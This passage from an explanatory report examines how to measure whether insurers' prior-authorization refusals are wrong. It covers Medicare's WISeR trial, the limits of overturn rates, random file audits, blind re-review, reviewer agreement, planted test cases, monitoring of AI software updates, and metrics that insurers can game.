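| Wrong refusals that stand | 0 | 80 | 240 |
| Payment before any cut | $450,000 | $490,000 | $570,000 |
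| Payment after a 10 percent cut | No cut | $441,000 | $513,000 |

With 100 wrong refusals, the contractor earns less than if it had made none. Above 125 it earns more, because the cut to its payment is capped. If clinics got four in five wrong refusals overturned instead, the contractor would need more than 500 to profit from them. The safeguard therefore depends on how easily clinics can get a refusal reversed, unless CMS uses its stronger sanctions. A June letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) relays complaints of phone waits of up to 90 minutes for a call with a reviewing clinician.

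DLA Piper recalls an earlier Medicare audit programme that paid contractors contingency fees, in which denials produced a large backlog of appeals.

### WISeR's first months

The results differ widely between contractors. EFF reports that two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which covers Washington state, refused more than it approved. According to Hanson, CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

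Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report of a different pattern in Texas, where about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 they reviewed, or 58 percent. Those reviews were more than a formality, though some approvals may have followed the arrival of a missing document. Both contractors work under the same payment formula, so pay alone can't explain the difference between the states. The states may also differ in which services doctors request and how well they document them.

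Delay has been the most common complaint. Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on February 6. Genzeon, the contractor there, took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, the contractor in Arizona, blamed technical problems that it said did not affect clinical review. Hanson points out that CMS's letters don't establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

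Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was a good default, since a contractor that can't review requests properly shouldn't refuse them.

A study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, measured changes in the amount of treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the first six months of the trial. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and the other targeted services by about 20 percent, with no significant change in services outside the trial. The data include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

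A count of procedures can't distinguish patients who avoided a useless injection from patients who gave up on a useful one. The number of procedures may also have fallen partly because clinics stopped requesting approval. When a clinic makes no request, the patient never receives a refusal, so no clinician reviews the case.

No appeal figures for WISeR appear to be public. In a letter to CMS, DelBene asked for the appeal and overturn rates. A low appeal rate would be hard to interpret, because a clinic has to risk not being paid before it can appeal.

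Congress may still end the WISeR trial. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but opponents could use the next spending bill to stop it. The temporary law that funds the government expires on December 11, 2026.

### Five causes and the signs they leave

Different pressures seem to affect these cases, and each would produce a different sign in an insurer's records. Any of these signs can also appear in an honest review.

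| Cause | Sign an auditor would see | Innocent explanation | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume targets | A few seconds per refusal, or refusals signed in blocks | The refusals rest on contract exclusions, so there is nothing clinical to read | Whether long files take more time than one-page files |
| Pay tied to savings | Refusals rise when the contract starts, mostly for services that earn the contractor most | Nobody enforced the rule before, or expensive services attract more misuse | Whether refusals also rose for doubtful services that earn the contractor nothing |
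| A summary that already argues for refusal | Identical reasons in many letters, in the software's wording | Many clinics leave out the same document, or a regulator prescribes the wording | Whether each letter mentions a fact from that patient's own records |
| No authority to override | Overrides near zero | The software is right, or it passes on only plain cases | What a reviewer would have to do to change a result |
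| Penalties for departing from a prediction | Cover ends on the predicted day unusually often | The prediction is accurate, or the nursing home planned the discharge around it | Whether staff who depart from predictions get worse appraisals |

These causes can reinforce each other. A physician with two minutes per case will rely on the summary, and if it supports refusal, she will rarely find a reason to override it. After a year of rare overrides, her manager may treat one as a mistake that needs explaining. Removing only one cause may then achieve little. For example, more time won't help reviewers who can't change the result, which was the position of Australia's aged care assessors.

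An override rate near zero is the sign auditors are most likely to misread. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals, 5 percent of them are wrong, and a careful clinician catches 70 percent of the wrong ones. She should override about 35. If she overrides none, she probably isn't reviewing. But if the software is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, even a careful clinician will often have nothing to override. An auditor who doesn't know the software's error rate can't tell these two situations apart. A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either, since reviewers may only be approving requests whose missing papers have arrived.

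The time spent on a case is an unreliable measure of how carefully it was reviewed. A pharmacist who only has to check one date in an old prescription may need 20 seconds, while another reviewer may leave a file open through lunch. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is better evidence, but some systems store a whole record as a single file, so their logs show that she opened it and not how far she read.

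Insurers can also produce the signs of careful review once they know what an auditor measures. If an insurer sets a minimum of ten minutes per file, some reviewers will leave files open for ten minutes. If it expects a certain number of overrides, they will reverse the decisions that cost the insurer least. The causes of perfunctory review are harder to disguise because they appear in contracts, job descriptions and appraisal forms. An auditor should ask for those documents first and check whether reviewers are paid the same for approvals and refusals, can change a result without a manager's consent, and are criticized for wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

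## Measuring whether the review works

An insurer can give its reviewers enough time, equal pay for either result and full authority to disagree with the software, and still refuse people it should have approved. Someone has to check its decisions against patients' records to find these errors. Most insurers and regulators use the overturn rate instead, because the appeals process produces it at no extra cost. The overturn rate can indicate a problem, but not how many refusals were wrong.

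### What the overturn rate can show

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

Reversals therefore made up 9.3 percent of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). The plans upheld another 2.2 percent, and nobody appealed the other 88.5 percent. If every reversal corrected an error and every upheld refusal was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. The figures in the nH Predict lawsuits also leave a wide range.

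Even the lower limit is uncertain, because some reversals don't correct an error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. If Ruth's missing colonoscopy report arrives during her appeal and the insurer then approves her drug, the first reviewer's decision may have been correct given the documents available at the time. If half of the 2024 reversals were like this, the lower limit would be 4.6 percent.

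Other reversals involve concessions by the patient's side. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* followed 206 cancer cases. Insurers authorised 67 after just a call between the treating doctor and the insurer's reviewer, and another 56 only after the clinic made changes the insurer had asked for. An insurer could count all 123 as reversals, although it got at least part of what it wanted in 56 of them.

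"Overturn rate" also has more than one meaning. *Variation in medical claim denials*, which covers bills for care already given, reports an overturn rate of 58.5 percent for Medicare Advantage hospital stays. This must be a share of all refusals, because the plans first refused 20.0 percent of these claims and 8.3 percent remained refused at the end. KFF's 80.7 percent is a share of appealed refusals only.

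The final denial rate is often more informative than the initial one. For doctors' and other professional services, Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 10.5 percent of claims and commercial insurers 7.8 percent, but their final denial rates were almost the same, at 4.1 and 4.2 percent.

### Comparing insurers and services

A high overturn rate can mean that an insurer makes poor first decisions or that it reviews appeals carefully. An insurer whose reviewers simply uphold every refusal has an overturn rate of zero.

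It is hard to tell from overturn rates for 2025 how well the review works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found rates of 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace. The 67 percent doesn't show a fall from 80.7 percent, because it covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers. The Medicare Advantage rate may be higher than the other two because plans must send every refusal they uphold to an independent reviewer, which gives them a reason to examine the appeal carefully first. If so, part of the higher rate is a sign of better review.

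The share of appealed denials that insurers reverse also varies by type of care. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests from June 2024 at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that the insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed denials of skilled nursing facility care. For the same insurers and month, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports reversal rates of 36 percent for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for rehabilitation hospitals. Individual insurers' rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14 to 86 percent.

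Federal rules now require insurers to publish figures each year, but these have no breakdown by service. They also exclude prescription drugs, so refusals like Ruth's don't appear in them. An insurer that reports reversing 0 percent of appeals doesn't have to say whether it rejected them all or received none. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the numbers behind the percentages and separate figures for drugs, but still no breakdown by service. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor that handled it.

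### Who appeals

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those an insurer has refused. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (June 2026) draws on 2025 interviews with 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. One in five said an insurer had refused care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of those had appealed. Many of the others had reasons unrelated to whether the refusal was correct, such as thinking an appeal would make no difference, doubting that they had the right to one, or not knowing whom to contact.

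The survey's appeal rate of about half is far above the 11.5 percent in Medicare Advantage. The survey covers younger people with different insurance, and they may be more likely to remember refusals they fought than ones they accepted. Some may also count a phone complaint as an appeal.

Among people who challenged a refusal of prior authorization, 30 percent said the insurer approved the recommended care, and a quarter got approval for a different kind of care. The insurer still refused in a third of cases. Nearly 80 percent of those who received a decision waited at least two weeks for it.

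The Commonwealth Fund doesn't report appeals separately for people with chronic illness, whom repeated refusals may either teach to appeal or lead to give up. One woman in the focus groups stopped seeking care for a continuing health problem after a refusal, and the problem remains unresolved. She won't be counted in later appeal figures because she has stopped making requests.

### What a random audit found

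To estimate how many refusals are wrong, an auditor has to pick refusals at random and read the files, whether or not anyone appealed. The HHS inspector general did this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), drawing 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Of these, 247 qualified for review.

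Coding specialists checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules. If a case depended on medical necessity, a physician chosen for the type of service read the records. If that physician thought the care was necessary, or wanted other opinions, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and had to reach consensus. The physician could find care unnecessary without a panel. Findings against the insurer therefore got more scrutiny than findings in its favour, which probably made the estimate of the insurer's errors conservative.

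The auditors estimated that 13.3 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.9 to 19.3 percent. Within three months, the insurers had reversed 2.8 percent of all the refusals, or about a fifth of the wrong ones. They had reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone had appealed. Appeals seem to have worked well for the people who used them but left most of the errors in place, though the numbers are small.

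Several of the wrong refusals involved chronic pain. One insurer refused a $297 scan for a 91-year-old with worsening chronic back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of supervised treatment, which Medicare doesn't require. Another refused spinal injections for a patient with osteoarthritis who had reported significant relief from two earlier sessions. The insurer had misread Medicare's limit on how many injections it covers.

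The 13 percent figure is out of date. Insurers' own clinical criteria caused many of these refusals, and since 2024 Medicare Advantage plans have been barred from using such criteria to refuse care that traditional Medicare would cover. Insurers' software has changed even more than the rules have.

No newer random audit of case files appears to be public. The 2026 studies cover far more people, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members according to PALTmed (2026), but they analyse rates of refusal and reversal rather than case files. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the skilled nursing refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the refusals appealed. By the same arithmetic as before, between 17.1 and 99.1 percent of all the refusals were wrong. Covering more people doesn't narrow that range unless someone examines the unappealed cases.

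### Sampling every route

An insurer can audit itself in the same way, provided it samples refusals from every route they can take. In an invented example, an insurer issues 50,000 refusals in a year and receives 5,000 appeals. Independent clinicians read 400 randomly chosen files from each group and decide whether the original refusal was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

| What happened to the refusal | Refusals | Wrong in the sample of 400 | Estimated wrong refusals |
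|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 45,000 | 40 | 4,500 |
| A clerk or software upheld it | 1,000 | 32 | 80 |
| A clerk or software reversed it | 1,000 | 100 | 250 |
| A clinician upheld it | 1,200 | 24 | 72 |
| A clinician reversed it | 1,800 | 240 | 1,080 |

The overturn rate is 56 percent. Clinicians corrected 94 percent of the wrong refusals that reached them (1,080 of 1,152), so the clinical review works well. But all appeals together corrected only 22 percent of wrong refusals (1,330 of 5,982). This insurer would gain more by improving its first decisions, or by reviewing some refusals that nobody appeals, than by training its appeal reviewers.

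The auditors should also check whether the complete file justified each reversal. Otherwise an insurer could reach a perfect correction rate by approving every appeal.

For 95 percent confidence, the required sample size is 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*², where *p* is the expected share of errors and *m* is the margin of error. With *p* at 10 percent and *m* at 3 percentage points, the sample needs about 385 cases. For large groups, this number hardly depends on the group's size, so 385 cases are enough for 45,000 refusals or for 4 million.

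A sample of 400 cases still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the unappealed group. A margin of error of 2.9 percentage points on 45,000 refusals is about 1,300 refusals either way, more than the number of errors the clinicians corrected all year. If the insurer can review more files, it should choose them from this group.

Reporting results by condition takes a larger total sample, because each condition needs its own 385 cases, or 139 if a wider margin of 5 points is acceptable. If the insurer refused only 60 requests from people with MS, the auditors can read all 60. They should also look separately at people with several conditions and at nursing home residents. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40 percent of nursing home residents' requests for skilled care, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. That difference needs explaining even if each refusal looks reasonable by itself.

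### Why the sample must include cases the software passed

An audit should include randomly chosen cases as well as those that software marks as doubtful, even though the marked cases contain more errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a check that used both. An expert who didn't know the software's verdicts reviewed 100 statements about heart disease that one program had accepted as correct. Some were chosen at random, and others were added because a second program disputed them. The expert found errors in 27.3 percent of the disputed statements and 2.2 percent of the randomly chosen ones.

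Five of the 100 statements were wrong. The researchers weighted each group by its true size and got an overall error rate of 3.2 percent. An insurer that samples extra doubtful refusals has to weight its results the same way, or it will overstate its error rate. If it checks only the doubtful refusals, it will miss the mistakes that its software doesn't flag.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared two ways of reviewing US food benefit cases in a simulation: reviewing only the cases that AI flagged, and combining those flags with ordinary review. When the AI detected only 60 percent of the detectable errors, the flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate, and the combination brought 25. The combination still did better when the AI detected all of those errors, with 27 jurisdictions reaching their target compared with 21, because ordinary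 review also finds errors in unflagged cases.

The random sample of appeals that never reached a clinician also gives the insurer the accurate error rates it needs to set its threshold for escalation.

### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, the second clinician doesn't know the first clinician's decision or the machine's recommendation. If the sample contains only refusals, she will know that the insurer refused every request, even with both removed from the file. The organisers should therefore mix in approved requests, for example one for every three refusals. This also lets them check for wrong approvals, which nobody appeals.

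The re-reviewers will make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the measured error rate most when wrong refusals are rare. Suppose 5 percent of refusals are wrong. A re-reviewer who recognises 80 percent of the wrong ones, and mistakenly marks 5 percent of the correct ones as wrong, will report that 8.75 percent are wrong, and more than half of the refusals she counts were actually correct.

If the insurer counts a refusal as wrong only when two such reviewers independently say so, the estimate falls to about 3.4 percent, which is too low. If a third reviewer settles their disagreements, the estimate is 5.2 percent, close to the true rate. Both figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Three clinicians who all believe that normal tests rule out severe illness will make the same mistake about the same patients, so the panel should include someone who treats the disease.

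### How far reviewers agree

Insurers already test whether their reviewers are consistent. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2024) sets a 90 percent target for experienced staff in audits at least once a year. MedStar Family Choice's *Inter-Rater Reliability/UM Decision Making* (2007), last revised in July 2026, cites a 2026 standard from NCQA, which accredits health plans.

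The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because reviewers who both favor one answer will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 cases and each upholds 70 percent, then by chance both would uphold 49 percent and both would reverse 9 percent, for 58 percent agreement. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

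Two reviewers who each uphold 95 of the same 100 refusals and agree on 90 would meet a target of 90 percent agreement. But their kappa is slightly below zero, because each reverses five refusals with no overlap.

*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* found something similar in English general practices. Pairs of reviewers read 2,064 records and agreed on 79.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.63. But of the 207 records in which at least one of them suspected a missed opportunity, they agreed on only 35. After they discussed the cases, agreement on missed opportunities rose to 84.8 percent. Discussion may have settled misunderstandings, or one reviewer may have given way, so an audit should keep the independent ratings as well as the agreed ones.

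Little published evidence exists on how often insurance reviewers agree on real appeals. The closest example from external review concerns proton therapy, an expensive form of radiotherapy. *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy* reports that three review organisations in New York approved 27.0, 59.3 and 58.8 percent of the appeals they decided between 2019 and 2024. Each organisation decided different cases, so the gap doesn't directly measure disagreement, but it is large enough to justify testing for it by sending the same files to all three.

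Assessments of work capacity have been studied more. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* cites a review of 23 studies from 12 countries, in which experts' judgements had low to fair reproducibility. Reproducibility was higher when assessments used a structured procedure and structured measures. An insurer whose reviewers disagree could therefore try giving them a common list of questions before concluding that the cases are too difficult.

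### Planted test cases

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so the insurer needs cases with known answers to check their accuracy. Blue Shield Promise's *Inter Rater Reliability Process* (2024) provides for yearly tests of physicians and other reviewers on hypothetical cases. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do on a busy day, so a better method is to put invented files into the normal queue. The insurer should tell staff that it does this, but not which files are invented.

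A version of Ruth's file would be a good test for automation bias among the insurer's reviewers. The letter about her pancreatitis is on page 63, the machine summary omits it, and the software recommends refusal. Half of the reviewers get the file with the summary and recommendation, and the other half get only the records. If the first group upholds the refusal more often, the difference is a measure of the bias.

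Some test cases should leave out a fact needed to decide the appeal, so that the right response is to ask for it. For such cases, the prediction task in the *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* includes the answer "insufficient" alongside "overturned" and "upheld". Past appeals can supply material for test cases, but a panel of specialists should set the answers, because the original reviewers may have been wrong.

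Fifty planted cases are enough to estimate roughly how often a department's reviewers catch errors. If they catch the error in 35, the catch rate is 70 percent, give or take 13 points. Five cases per reviewer would show almost nothing about individuals, so managers shouldn't use individual results in appraisals.

### Following patients afterwards

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong about what happens to the patient. *Factors affecting decisions of an HMO Drug Exemptions Committee* followed 335 requests for drugs that a health plan didn't normally cover. The committee was unanimous in 98 percent of its approvals and 96 percent of its refusals. Over a median of 33 months, the patients' outcomes matched the decision in 76.2 percent of approvals but only 47.2 percent of refusals.

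There were only 53 refusals, and an outcome is an imperfect test of a decision. A patient may do well without a drug that was still a reasonable choice, or do badly despite receiving it. The committee members also decided together, which makes unanimity easier to reach. Even so, a committee has good reason to re-examine its refusals if fewer than half of them match what later happens.

In chronic illness, the most useful outcome to measure is often the gap in treatment. Ruth's insurer could record the date her dose was due and the date she received it. If it decided her appeal in 20 days but she went five weeks without the drug, a report on decision times would show a success. Other outcomes to record are flares, hospital admissions, falls, lost function and moves into residential care. Follow-up should last at least a year for an illness that comes and goes, and it should include people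 who never appealed.

These harms are common enough to measure. Kannry and colleagues summarise a review by Murphy and colleagues of 25 studies of prior authorization. Twenty of the studies reported delays or gaps in care, and 12 of those 20 also reported adverse events as a result. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 28 percent of people who were refused prior authorization said the refusal made a health problem worse. Bair wants the evaluation of WISeR to include outcomes that matter to patients.

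The insurer can compare similar patients whose appeals were close, or compare outcomes when similar files happened to go to different reviewers. Both methods give weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but they are better than comparing all patients who won their appeals with all who lost, because those who won may have been sicker from the start.

### Wrong refusals with and without AI

When Mello and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no study had compared wrongful refusals made with and without AI. According to Becker's Payer Issues, they defined wrongful refusals as those reversed on appeal. A study that used this definition would miss every wrongful refusal that nobody appealed, and its result could change if AI made appeals easier to write.

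No such comparison seems to have appeared since. The nearest is *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), from a company that sells this software. It compares the system's outputs with nurses' decisions to see whether error rates differ between groups of patients. The system only approves requests or sends them to a person, and the paper doesn't measure how it affects refusals. The nurses reviewed the cases after the software had made its recommendations, so if they could see those recommendations, some of their agreement may be automation bias.

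According to the inspector general's 2026 figures, naviHealth refused 14 percent of requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11 percent when insurers handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts UnitedHealth's own reversal rate at 99.7 percent. But naviHealth may receive different patients, and the other reviewers may use AI too, so these figures can't isolate the effect of software.

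An insurer could test how seeing the machine's output affects clinicians' decisions by randomly assigning files to clinicians who see it or to clinicians who don't. Blinded reviewers would then re-judge a sample from both groups. The insurer would need about 1,350 refusals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 7 percent of refusals being wrong. It should also compare wrong refusals per 1,000 requests, because software that doubled the number of refusals could harm twice as many people without changing the share of refusals that are wrong.

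### After a model or a coverage rule changes

An evaluation covers only the software and rules in use at the time. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that a hospital may not know when a vendor updates a model. An insurer can require notice in its contract and record the model version with every decision. It can also run a fixed set of test files through the system every week. If the answers change without an announced update, someone should find out why.

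Before a planned update, the insurer can run the old and new versions of the system on the same files and have clinicians read the cases where the decisions differ. This takes much less clinician time than re-reading every file, but it misses errors that both versions make, so the random sample has to continue.

Kellogg and colleagues also propose monitoring a model by its abilities, such as summarising, rather than by task. In their example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary. Staff report missing information only occasionally for each kind, so the hospital has to combine the reports to see that the model drops facts when the input is too long. An insurer that uses one model to summarise first requests, appeals and notes of phone calls could miss the same fault if three departments keep separate records. The fault would affect people with chronic illness most, because they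 have the longest files.

Small monthly samples often miss a rise in the error rate. If the usual rate is 10 percent, a sample of 100 will contain 17 or more errors by chance only about once in 50 months, so 17 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. But if the true rate rises to 15 percent, a monthly sample will reach 17 only about a third of the time. A quarterly sample of 300, with a trigger of 41 errors, would detect the same rise about three times in four. A sample of 300 is also worth taking in the first month after a major change.

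A change in coverage rules can raise the overturn rate even when reviewers work exactly as before. If an insurer stops requiring patients to try methotrexate first, for example, appeals that used to fail will succeed. Auditors should judge each decision by the rule in force on its date. Someone also has to correct the answers to the planted cases, or the test will penalise reviewers who apply the new rule. Mello and colleagues warn that a model's training data may not include recent changes in coverage policy, so the first appeals under a new rule deserve extra checks.

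### Measures that invite gaming

Rewarding people for any single figure gives them a reason to improve the figure rather than the decisions. For example, KFF reports that in 2024 Elevance denied 4.2 percent of prior authorization requests and UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent. Elevance handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so they denied nearly the same number per 1,000 members, about 126 at Elevance and 128 at UnitedHealth. An insurer can lower its denial rate without helping anyone by requiring approval for services it almost always approves.

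| Measure | Easy way to improve it | What to measure beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Low denial rate | Require approval for more routine services | Refusals per 1,000 members |
| Low overturn rate | Uphold more appeals | Errors found in blind re-review |
| Few appeals | Make appeals harder to file | A survey of people whose requests the insurer refused |
| Short median decision time | Approve easy requests at once and let hard ones wait | The slowest 5 percent of decisions, and days without treatment |
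| High agreement between reviewers | Let them confer, or follow the software | Independent ratings of planted cases |
| High correction rate | Approve every appeal | Unjustified reversals |

The median time can be especially misleading for chronic illness. KFF found medians of about one day for standard requests in 2025, but insurers don't have to report how much longer the slower half of requests take. That half may well include most of the patients with long medical records.

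Insurers can also game the companion measures, though this takes more effort. An insurer that chooses which files the auditors read can leave out unfavourable ones, and one that knows the sampling date can review cases more carefully that week. A regulator or outside auditor should draw the sample from the complete list of refusals, after the decisions have gone out. The list has to include partial approvals and requests the insurer closed as incomplete, because relabelling a refusal is the simplest way to keep it out of the audit.
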